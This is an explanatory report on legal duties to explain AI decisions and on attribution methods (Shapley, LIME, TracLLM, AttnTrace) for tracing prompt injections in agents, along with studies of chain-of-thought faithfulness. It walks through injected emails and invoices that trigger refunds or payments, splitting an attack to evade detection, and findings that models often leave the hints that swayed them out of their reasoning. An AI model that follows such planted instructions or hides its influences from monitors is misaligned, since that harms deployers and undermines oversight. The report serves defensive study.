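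Article 14 covers human oversight. The people supervising a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations. The article mentions interpretation tools as a factor in judging whether people can interpret the output. A bank employee reviewing a refused loan might need to see the applicant's debts and payment history, but Article 14 might not require any explanation of the model's internal computation.

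**Article 15**, which covers security, doesn't mention explanation or interpretability. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. A provider could look for a poisoned component by examining activations, or use another measure. Under the Act, the test for either would be whether it dealt with the attack.

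The three articles are therefore a poor basis for calling explainability a security requirement. The legislature drew a similar distinction in 2026, when it listed "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" and "a lack of transparency" as separate risks in a recital to its amendments.

#### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Those amendments are the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 15 and the rules on classifying high-risk systems. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their authorities.

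| Provision | Systems covered | Who receives the explanation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | High-risk | The deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Article 14 | High-risk | The people supervising the system | Same dates |
| Article 15 | High-risk | Nobody; it concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Same dates |
| Article 86 | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | The person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper; practical effect before December 2027 uncertain |

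Systems already in use get more time. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system put into service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is not obvious whether a new version of a hosted model would count as a significant change. The European Parliament and Council say only that the extra time lasts as long as the system's design "remains unchanged", so a deployer relying on it should record every version change.

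#### Article 86 and the person affected

Article 86 comes closest to the ordinary idea of a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

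The Article 86 right is wider than the GDPR right in one respect, because it covers decisions made by a human who relied on a machine's output. If a manager rejects a job applicant after an AI system ranks her last, the applicant can't easily say that a computer decided alone, but Article 86 could still help her. The right is narrower in other respects, because it covers only the uses in Annex III and does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect and remain secondary to the GDPR. A manual from the Austrian Social Ministry presents the right more favourably, on the grounds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Both views may be correct, since a right that covers few cases can still matter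 a great deal in those cases.

On paper, Article 86 already applies, though its start date is hard to settle. Under the general rule, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless an exception applies. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to the article. Steptoe, a law firm, also notes that obligations the Omnibus doesn't address keep their original dates.

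But Article 86 applies to decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the article that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply to them until December 2027. The rule for existing systems is a bigger obstacle. Read literally, it exempts a high-risk system already in service from the whole Act, including Article 86, until someone significantly redesigns the system after that date. The argument for applying Article 86 sooner is that Annex III already lists the uses, and that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 by name, as it did many other articles.

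The first argument seems stronger, but a deployer would be unwise to rely on it to refuse an explanation. The GDPR already entitles people to an explanation of decisions a computer makes alone. If a human made the decision with a machine's help, preparing a short explanation now is much cheaper than testing the point in court.

#### When the regulator asks

A deployer may also owe an explanation to a regulator. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, order companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. A company can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information, and the office can impose daily penalties on one that won't cooperate.

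This power mainly covers companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, including companies in the same corporate group. It also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The shop and the bookkeeping firm each built a system on someone else's model, so they would normally answer to a national authority instead. An official investigating an attack might ask the firm how its agent decides to pay an invoice, and the firm would need to have that information. The European Parliament and Council do not require the explanation to come from inside the model.

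### Data protection guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the strongest official language about interpretability. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) calls interpretability and explainability "sine qua non" and describes them as prerequisites for complying with the institutions' data protection obligations.

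The guidance draws the line between the two words where Novack does. Its example of an interpretable model is a formula for estimating property prices:

Price = 100,000 + (50 × surface in square metres) + (10,000 × rooms) + (30,000 × postcode score)

A reader can see that an extra room adds 10,000 to the estimate, but no one can read a large language model this way. If the guidance required that level of understanding, it would rule out every chatbot an EU institution might want to use.

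The measures it suggests are much milder. An institution should document the type of model, where the training data came from, how accurate the system is for different groups, and what it can't do. It should also consider techniques such as LIME or SHAP, and analyse the system's outputs statistically. An institution could do all of this without interpreting the model's internal activations. The guidance also says that it is not "a set of compliance guidelines", and it is addressed to EU institutions under their own data protection regulation, not to private companies. It is at most useful advice for the shop or the bookkeeping firm, though a supplier to EU institutions may well meet its questions in a call for tenders.

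One sentence in the EDPS guidance does support a security reading. It gives, as one reason for wanting explainability, that an organisation should be able to detect when somebody is misusing its AI system. But none of the suggested measures is a test for misuse. A model card won't reveal an attack that happens after it was written. Statistical analysis of outputs might, if somebody runs it often enough and knows what an attack would look like. The guidance's separate chapter on security covers leaks of training data, breaches of stored data and exposure through programming interfaces.

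### Lending and banking

Finance has had these duties the longest. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an application to notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Lenders must still send these adverse-action notices in 2026, with no exception for AI.

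Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to state their principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. An American notice can therefore be much less detailed than the explanation the EU's Court of Justice expects.

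An honest explanation can still be difficult to write. If a lender asks a language model for a yes or no on a whole application, the lender may have no sound way to tell which factors were the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. An agency can withdraw a circular, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation. This is a strong reason to use a decision process people can understand, and it applies equally whether or not anyone attacks the lender.

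US banking agencies also publish guidance on model risk, which is the risk that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or uses a good one badly. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance doesn't cover generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A bank can therefore record that its language model is outside the guidance, but the model still needs controls, and a loan refused by the model still needs reasons.

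The Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors, published *Managing explanations* in 2025. The paper found that existing rules on model risk often imply a need for explainability, without stating it, through requirements on documentation, validation and independent review. It also warned that common explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable, so a supervisor who insists on an explanation may get a wrong one.

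The institute would let supervisors accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided that the bank manages the risk by other means. This is sensible, though it works better for some duties than others. A bank can add monitoring and human review to a model that forecasts losses across a portfolio, but extra monitoring can't replace the reasons that the law entitles a refused borrower to receive.

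### Do the two deployments owe anybody an explanation?

The support assistant, as described, tells customers where their parcels are and makes no decision that would trigger any of these duties. A wrong delivery date is annoying but has no legal or comparable effect, and Annex III does not list answering questions about orders. Customers can ask for a copy of their personal data whether or not the shop uses an assistant.

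The shop does have a duty to disclose. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that this article has applied generally since 2 August 2026, with a later date for one part about marking AI-generated content. A notice at the top of the chat would meet this duty without explaining any of the assistant's answers.

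Paying invoices is not an Annex III use, so Articles 13, 14 and 86 don't cover the payments agent, although it can do far more damage than the assistant. Extending the agent to look for fraud wouldn't change this, because Annex III's entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

Routine payments by the firm's agent probably create no right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. Customers that are companies have no GDPR rights of their own. Sole traders do, and a €9,200 payment to a fraudster certainly affects them, but the GDPR describes the relevant decisions as ones that evaluate "personal aspects" of somebody, such as reliability or economic situation. An agent that matches an invoice to an order and pays it doesn't normally evaluate anyone. The firm's contract may still require it to tell the customer where the money went, and it would be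 foolish not to do so.

That could change if the agent started refusing invoices from suppliers it judged unreliable, and one of them was a self-employed electrician who depends on prompt payment. The agent would then be assessing a person, and the refusal might affect her seriously. The firm should assume that she can ask for the reasons, even though she isn't its customer.

#### The assistant that refuses credit

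Now suppose the shop lets customers pay in instalments. A customer asks to spread a €600 purchase over six months, and the assistant refuses after checking her order history and past payments. The assistant still runs on the same hosted model and can't send money, but the shop's legal position is quite different.

The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant automated decision. A shop that refuses credit this way must have one of the three permitted grounds for automating the decision. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must give customers a way to reach a person and contest the result. It must tell customers about the automated decision when it collects their data, and explain a refusal if they ask.

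National rules implementing the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which apply from 20 November 2026, give consumers a right to a clear explanation when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. Consumers can also ask for a person to review the assessment. Article 86 of the AI Act may add little here because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

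The rest of the AI Act will apply later. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules moved to December 2027. If the shop launches the feature after that date, it will have to comply with Articles 13, 14 and 15 from the start. As both provider and deployer, it would have to write and follow instructions for a model it can't inspect. If it launches earlier, it may get the extra time allowed for existing systems until it changes the design.

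If the shop also lends to customers in the United States, it will need to send adverse-action notices with the principal reasons for each refusal.

To meet all these duties, the shop would do better to take the decision away from the language model than to ask the model why it refused. Ordinary software could refuse instalments to anyone who has missed two payments in the past year, and the assistant could pass on the result. The shop could then truthfully tell the customer, "You missed payments in March and May. With only one missed payment, we would have approved you." It would know this was the reason because it wrote the rule. A fixed rule written entirely by people also falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, although the GDPR would still apply to the automated refusal.

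The same change also makes the decision harder to manipulate. If the model decides, a customer can type an instruction to ignore missed payments, and the model may sometimes follow it. Software that decides from the payment records never reads the customer's message. The shop should test this by submitting such instructions from an account with two missed payments and checking that the software still refuses.

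## What scoring the parts of an input can show

A lender can test whether a missed payment led to a refusal by removing it from the application and running the model again. Attribution methods extend this test to every part of an input, whether the parts are single words, passages or whole documents. They remove or vary the parts, record how the output changes, and give each part a score for its contribution. LIME and SHAP, the two methods mentioned most often in standards, work this way. In security, the main use for these scores is finding which text made a model do something it shouldn't have.

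### Dividing the credit

Suppose another shop has an assistant that, unlike the order-lookup assistant, reads customers' emails and can call a refund tool. An employee asks it to deal with a complaint. It retrieves an email that contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and it issues the refund. An investigator then runs the model many times with both the employee's request and the email, with each alone, and with neither, and counts the refund calls in each case.

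| Text the model receives | Chance that it calls the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| The employee's question alone | 0.04 |
| The email alone | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Together the two texts raise the chance by 0.88, but how much each contributes depends on which is added first. The question adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after the email. The email adds 0.48 if it comes first and 0.86 if it comes after the question. The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of sharing a team's winnings, averages each text's contribution over the two possible orders. The question gets (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21 and the email gets (0.48 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.67, which add up to 0.88.

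For an input with *n* parts, the score of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every set *R* of the other parts, including the empty set. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in *R* come before part *i*. The term *v*(*R*) is the chance of the output when the model receives only the parts in *R*, so the second bracket is how much adding part *i* changes that chance.

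The question adds 0.02 by itself and the email adds 0.48. The remaining 0.38 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. So 0.19 of the question's 0.21 comes from an effect it could not have caused alone, which makes the score a poor measure of the employee's share of the blame.

An exact calculation requires measuring the model's behaviour on every subset of the parts, which takes up to 2ⁿ evaluations for n parts. Two texts require four evaluations, twenty require about a million, and fifty require more than 10¹⁵. Fifty retrieved documents is a realistic number for a system that searches a database.

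### Cheaper scores

Practical methods therefore take shortcuts. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, usually estimates those values from samples. One way is to add the parts one at a time in a random order, record how much each one changes the output, and repeat with other orders.

LIME removes random sets of parts from an input, fits a weighted sum to the model's resulting outputs, and uses each part's weight as its score. ContextCite adapts this method to the documents a language model reads. A weighted sum can't properly represent two texts that matter only in combination.

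Leave-one-out is even simpler. It removes one part and measures how far the chance falls. In the refund example, it gives the email 0.86 and the question 0.40, which add up to more than the total rise. It does worse when an attacker repeats an instruction. If two emails both contain the refund instruction, removing either one changes little because the other still works, so both can score close to zero.

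Gradient methods calculate how fast the chance of the output would change if the numbers representing a word moved very slightly, without removing the word. One pass backwards through the model gives a score for every word, but only someone with the weights can run it. The refund investigator wants to know what would have happened without the email, and removing the email is a much bigger change than a gradient measures.

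### Tracing an attack back to its text

The best evidence that attribution is useful in security comes from investigating attacks afterwards, when someone has noticed a bad output and wants to find its source. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does this for long inputs.

To find the five passages that mattered most out of 200, for example, TracLLM divides them into eight groups of 25, scores each group as a single text, and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It halves those groups, scores the halves, keeps the best five again, and repeats this until each group contains one passage. When it scores texts by adding them in sampled orders, it averages only the largest fifth of each text's contributions, because a text that completes an argument adds little until the rest of the argument is there. It then gives each passage the highest of its scores from three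 scoring methods.

Wang and colleagues tested it by planting instructions in long documents from three datasets. The instructions told Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to give a particular wrong answer to a question. Each tool had to select five 100-word passages. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages with planted text that the tool selected.

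Some of the same researchers then built a faster tool, AttnTrace, and tested it against the first (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). It uses the attention weights linking each word of the input to the model's answer. AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage, because most words in a malicious passage are unremarkable. It also repeats the calculation on random selections of the passages, because several malicious texts with the same aim can split the model's attention between them. The results below are for documents averaging about 11,000 words, each with an instruction planted five times.

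| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley, five random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

Recall could not reach 1 here, because some instructions ran across two passages and the tools could name only five. More surprisingly, showing the model each passage on its own did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. That works when any one of the planted texts is enough to cause the wrong answer. In another test, Wang and colleagues split an attack into two texts, one giving Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output it. TracLLM found 95% of the malicious texts, but scoring passages one at a time found 14%, so a careful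 attacker has good reason to split an instruction this way.

A ranking is much stronger evidence if removing the top-ranked texts stops the bad output. In a version of the experiment with three planted instructions per document, Wang and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3% by deleting the five passages that TracLLM identified. They also tested a health-records agent whose memory an attacker had poisoned, and the success rate fell from 93% to zero.

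The tool always returns five passages, however many caused the output. With one planted instruction, its recall was 0.93 but its precision was 0.24, so roughly four of the five passages were false positives. An investigator should treat the result as a shortlist and delete the passages one at a time, and then in combination, to see which ones affect the output.

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) records where each retrieved document sits in the prompt, replays the prompt with suspicious passages masked, and narrows them down to the shortest passage whose removal disrupts the attack. It keeps that passage separate from the text that merely explains why the answer had support. An investigator with both passages can point to specific characters in a specific file, which is far easier to defend in a dispute than a heat map.

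#### Without the model's weights

Some of these methods also work on hosted models. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, TracLLM can compare the wording of each new answer with that of the original answer. The split-attack test used this method on the hosted model GPT-4o-mini. AttnTrace needs the attention weights, so for a hosted model its developers substitute an open one. The result describes how the open model processes the text, so the investigator should confirm it by deleting the passage and running the hosted model again.

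The same check is sensible even with the right model. *CiteShade* (2026), a paper on attacks that make a system cite the wrong source, cautions that attention maps are not reliable causal evidence and bases its own claims on deletion. It also distinguishes the source a model cites from the source that caused the answer. TracLLM's tests showed how easily the two can differ. When asked to cite its sources, GPT-4o identified 88% of the poisoned texts in one dataset, but 50% when the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each text.

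### Longer histories

An agent may read a malicious email, look up three accounts and write itself a note before it sends money. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a simple case, in which a personal assistant with access to private emails retrieves one containing malicious instructions. The scores identify the returned email body, and then the injected phrases inside it.

Larger tests have been less encouraging. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,351 records of agents at work and labelled the main cause of each final action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 54% of cases. The figure was 85% when the cause came immediately before the action, but 37% when other steps came between them. Leave-one-out is a deliberately simple method, and language models helped to write the labels, some of which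 people could reasonably dispute. Even so, the drop is to be expected, because each intermediate step can carry the attacker's aim forward after the original email is removed.

The source of an agent's action also depends on what the auditor asks about it. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. If an auditor asks why the agent was allowed to cancel, the source is a policy, but if the auditor asks where the booking number came from, the source is the customer's message. Their system takes the auditor's question as input and uses three small open models to find the relevant step, so it doesn't need access to the agent's own model. It identified the right source for 64.5% of questions, against 60.4% for a leading general-purpose model's best result. That is good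 enough to speed up a search through logs, but an auditor who relied on it alone would be wrong about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues also say that it traces the visible record, not the model's internal computation.

For the €9,200 payment, the bookkeeping firm could score the passages of the invoice and the supplier's emails. If a line of white text on page two scored highest, and removing it made the payment request disappear, the firm would have strong evidence of prompt injection. But the highest-scoring passage might simply be the new bank details. Attribution measures influence but can't show whether it was legitimate, so the firm would learn very little from this result. The agent is supposed to take the account number from the invoice, and an honest invoice would produce the same scores.

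#### Before the action

*AttriGuard* (2026) tries to make that distinction while the agent is running. The user's request is normally the main cause of an agent's next action, and the documents it reads supply evidence and details, but in a prompt injection attack a document becomes the decisive cause. AttriGuard therefore tests whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if the documents could supply facts but not instructions.

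If software blocks the calls that fail this test, attribution becomes part of a security control, and an auditor can try to get a forbidden call past it. The test suits the refund assistant because the employee never asked for a refund. It suits the payments agent less well because nobody types a request for each payment, and a standing instruction to pay valid invoices would justify almost any transfer, including one to a fraudster.

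### What the scores leave out

Every score compares the input with an alternative, called the baseline. The refund example compared the malicious email with no email. Suppose the investigator instead replaces the malicious email with an ordinary one from a customer who wants a refund. The assistant might then call the tool with probability 0.10 without the employee's question and 0.60 with it. The Shapley scores would become 0.45 for the question and 0.35 for the malicious email, which reverses their order.

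Both calculations are valid. The first explains why the assistant issued a refund instead of doing nothing, and the second explains why it was more likely to issue one than it would have been after a normal complaint. If an incident report gives the scores without the baseline, readers can't tell which comparison the scores explain.

A low score can also mislead. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026) note that if a model learned a fact in training, removing a document that contains the fact may not change the answer. The document then scores close to zero even though it supports the answer. They compared the rankings that four methods, including TracLLM, produced before and after fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, agreement was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

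This matters for the bookkeeping firm because it fine-tuned its model on its own invoices. Those invoices may have included a supplier's usual bank details, so an invoice that repeats them could look irrelevant. This matters less for a fraudster's new account number, which the model has probably never seen.

#### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises the most serious mathematical objection. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's average output. When a model adds up separate effects, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

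Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether somebody who sees only a feature's score can tell how the model would react to a change in that feature, for example whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. They prove that for sufficiently flexible models, any test based on the score satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly rules out a behaviour that is absent. Both rates are for the worst case, in which the test does only as well as a coin toss, so the theorem does not show that every score is useless for every model.

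The proof relies on the baseline, which lies at an income very different from the applicant's. One can change the model's behaviour around the baseline until the score takes any chosen value, without changing its behaviour near the applicant's income. A positive score is therefore possible whether more income would help or hurt the applicant.

In experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but none of the methods did well on the images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a similar result for very simple functions whose features are correlated, and finds that scoring features in groups can avoid the problem.

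These results only partly apply to language models. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that a feature can take many values, as income can, whereas a retrieved email is either in the prompt or not. Running the model with and without the email directly tests the effect of including it. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict TracLLM's results on how often the tool finds planted text.

But a weaker version of the problem survives. Compare the refund assistant with a second invented model.

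| | Neither text | Question alone | Email alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Second model | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The Shapley scores are 0.21 and 0.67 in both models. Yet deleting the email cuts the chance of a refund to 0.04 in the first model and only to 0.23 in the second, which plainly has another problem. Two scores can't preserve four measurements, and far more is lost with fifty documents. The full theorem also becomes relevant again for questions about how the model would respond to a reworded email, because wording can vary in countless ways.

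Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly, many times if necessary. In one of their examples, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms. Testing the effect of a single suspicious email takes far fewer, since fifty runs with it and fifty without would easily distinguish 0.90 from 0.04.

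### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish explanations by the interests of the people involved. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, while a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations produced after the fact cannot achieve the law's aims in the bank's situation, because the bank has too much choice over their content.

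A lender can influence an explanation without lying, by choosing the explanation method and its settings, the data to compare the applicant with, and to some extent the exact shape of the model. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different explanations of the "you would have got the loan if" kind for each individual in a standard credit dataset. In their test on medical data, two models that agreed on 94% of predictions had different SHAP scores even for a case where they agreed. They also trained one classifier properly and another on random labels, and found the SHAP explanations hard to tell apart.

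All of this concerns models that read tables with perhaps one or two dozen columns. Someone explaining a language model has even more choices, such as whether to divide the text into sentences or pages, whether to delete or replace a passage, which words of the output to explain, and which stand-in model to use.

Attribution also has a bias that no setting can remove. It divides responsibility among the parts of the input, so causes outside the input get no score. If the bookkeeping firm reports that the fraudster's invoice scored 0.67, the customer may not think to ask why the agent could pay a new account without verification. Poisoned fine-tuning data would get no score either, although the phrase in the invoice that triggered its effect might.

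An attack trace has an advantage over a loan explanation because another party can check it. With the logged prompt and the same version of the model, the customer's expert can delete the named passage and count how often the payment request still appears. Bordt and colleagues would reply that the expert is then testing the model's decisions directly and no longer needs the explanation. That is largely right, but the expert still has to know which of 200 passages to delete. The firm should choose its method and baseline before an incident, and hand over the raw counts along with the scores. The shop may be unable to offer a repeat test if its provider has withdrawn the version that gave the original answer.

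### What an explanation can give away

Attribution scores also reveal information about the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor's property-price formula is a simple example of the risk. Someone who receives only prices needs four well-chosen requests to work out the formula. If each price comes with its gradients, one request is enough, because the gradients are the formula's three multipliers. A language model has billions of weights, and a few scores for passages of text are far too little information to reveal them.

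There is little evidence on whether explanations leak training data. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) warns that giving people confidence figures with a decision and its explanation could help with membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. It suggests limiting how many explanations a person can request. But the paper is a legal analysis with no measurements, and the research it cites on the attack dates from 2017, before the current kind of language model existed. It justifies a limit on requests, which is easy to impose, but gives no basis for estimating how much a deployed language model would leak.

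Fresz and colleagues also advise against explaining a decision to one person by showing them other people's training records. If the bookkeeping firm's agent justified a payment by showing the most similar invoice from the fine-tuning data, one customer would see another's supplier, prices and bank details.

For most deployers, the text in the prompt is more likely to leak. A tool that highlights the passages behind an answer may display the deployer's standing instructions or an internal document the user has no right to read. Users should see only passages they already have permission to open. OWASP's advice to withhold technical detail from attackers also applies to the scores.

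## What a model's own stated reasons can show

Some deployers explain a bad output by asking the model why it produced it, because this takes one run and returns an answer in fluent English. Tracing the output to its source by deleting passages can take hundreds of runs. Other deployers offer the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. The model generates both token by token, but it writes the explanation only after the answer, and this difference in timing affects how strong each is as evidence.

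### A reason written afterwards

After the payments agent sends €9,200 to a fraudster, an employee types, "Why did you pay this invoice?" The software adds the question to the transcript and runs the model again, and the model computes a likely continuation. People mostly pay invoices because the invoices match an order, and the training text contains many such explanations. The model is therefore likely to answer, "The invoice matched the purchase order and was due on Friday," whether or not the match contributed to the payment.

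The model wrote its explanation after the payment had gone through, so the explanation can't have contributed to the payment. The model also couldn't look up its reason, because no part of the system had stored one. The explanation could still be right, because the model rereads the transcript and the original cause of the payment may affect what it writes. But nobody can tell from the wording whether that happened.

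The firm can roughly test the model's stated reasons by adding a payment the agent never made to a copy of the transcript, then asking the model why it made that payment. If the model explains the fake payment as confidently as the real one, the firm should put little weight on either explanation.

### Reasoning written before the action

Reasoning text is more useful because it comes before the payment request. If the reasoning contains "the invoice gives new bank details, so I'll use those", the model processes that sentence again when it writes the account number, and the sentence may well affect the result.

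A model's written reasoning is not a log of its computation, because each run of the model adds only one token to the text. Attention also lets a model that is writing a payment request use information directly from the invoice, without that information ever appearing in its reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats reasoning text as something a model learns to write because it helps produce the output. Training that rewards correct answers doesn't necessarily reward a full account of what influenced those answers, so the text may lack information a monitor needs. The paper also describes extra training that restored much of this information in models whose reasoning had become less informative.

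A stored copy of a model's reasoning accurately records what the model wrote, but that text may not accurately explain why the model acted. Researchers call the accuracy of that explanation faithfulness, and they have a standard way to measure it.

### The hint test

The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches its answer to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

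faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted option where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When Anthropic's researchers trained models in a way that made them exploit such hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

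Those models date from early 2025. In March 2026 Young published a larger version of the test, with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the response acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) and were almost unrelated to model size.

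How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the bookkeeping firm might plausibly use, acknowledged 85% of hints overall but 17% of that second type. An overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will acknowledge a particular kind of influence, and none of Young's hints was much like a forged invoice.

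The percentages also depend on the grading method. When Young used keyword rules backed by a panel of three models, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68% to 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% with Young's judge, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different grading standards. Some switches to the hinted answer may also have happened by chance, because a model whose answers vary between two options can give the hinted one without being influenced by the hint. Even so, three of the 12 models failed to mention the hint in more than 30% of cases under both grading methods.

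#### The answer reveals less than the reasoning

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same experiment to compare the reasoning with the answer a user sees. Young searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
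| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the reasoning texts contained such a word, but none of the 819 answers did. A firm that ran this model and stored only its final messages would discard nearly all evidence of this kind.

A keyword search counts even a passing mention, which helps explain why so few cases here fall under "neither". In Young's other paper, a judge decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and found no such acknowledgement in about 30% of cases. Young did not ask the models afterwards what had influenced them, so neither figure measures the reasons a model gives on request.

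#### If the reasoning doesn't mention something

An investigator can use a faithfulness rate to work out how much a missing mention is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone reads the reasoning, that a hidden instruction caused the payment, and let *f* be the faithfulness rate. Assume for simplicity that the reasoning never mentions an influence that wasn't there. If the reasoning doesn't mention the instruction, the probability that it caused the payment anyway is

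P(influence | no mention) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)]

If the investigator starts at 50% and *f* is 0.70, the probability falls to 23%. It falls to 9% if *f* is 0.90, and to 39% if *f* is 0.36. The missing mention is evidence, but it is not enough on its own to justify closing a fraud case.

The firm doesn't know *f* for instructions hidden in invoices, and Young's figures are a weak substitute. It could run its own version of the test by planting harmless instructions in copies of old invoices and, for those that change the agent's behaviour, counting how often the agent mentions them in its reasoning.

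### Enough to catch a problem

A monitor doesn't need a complete explanation of why a model acted. The model's written reasoning could omit half of what influenced a payment and still include "this account looks wrong, but I'll pay anyway", which is enough for software to stop the payment and alert someone.

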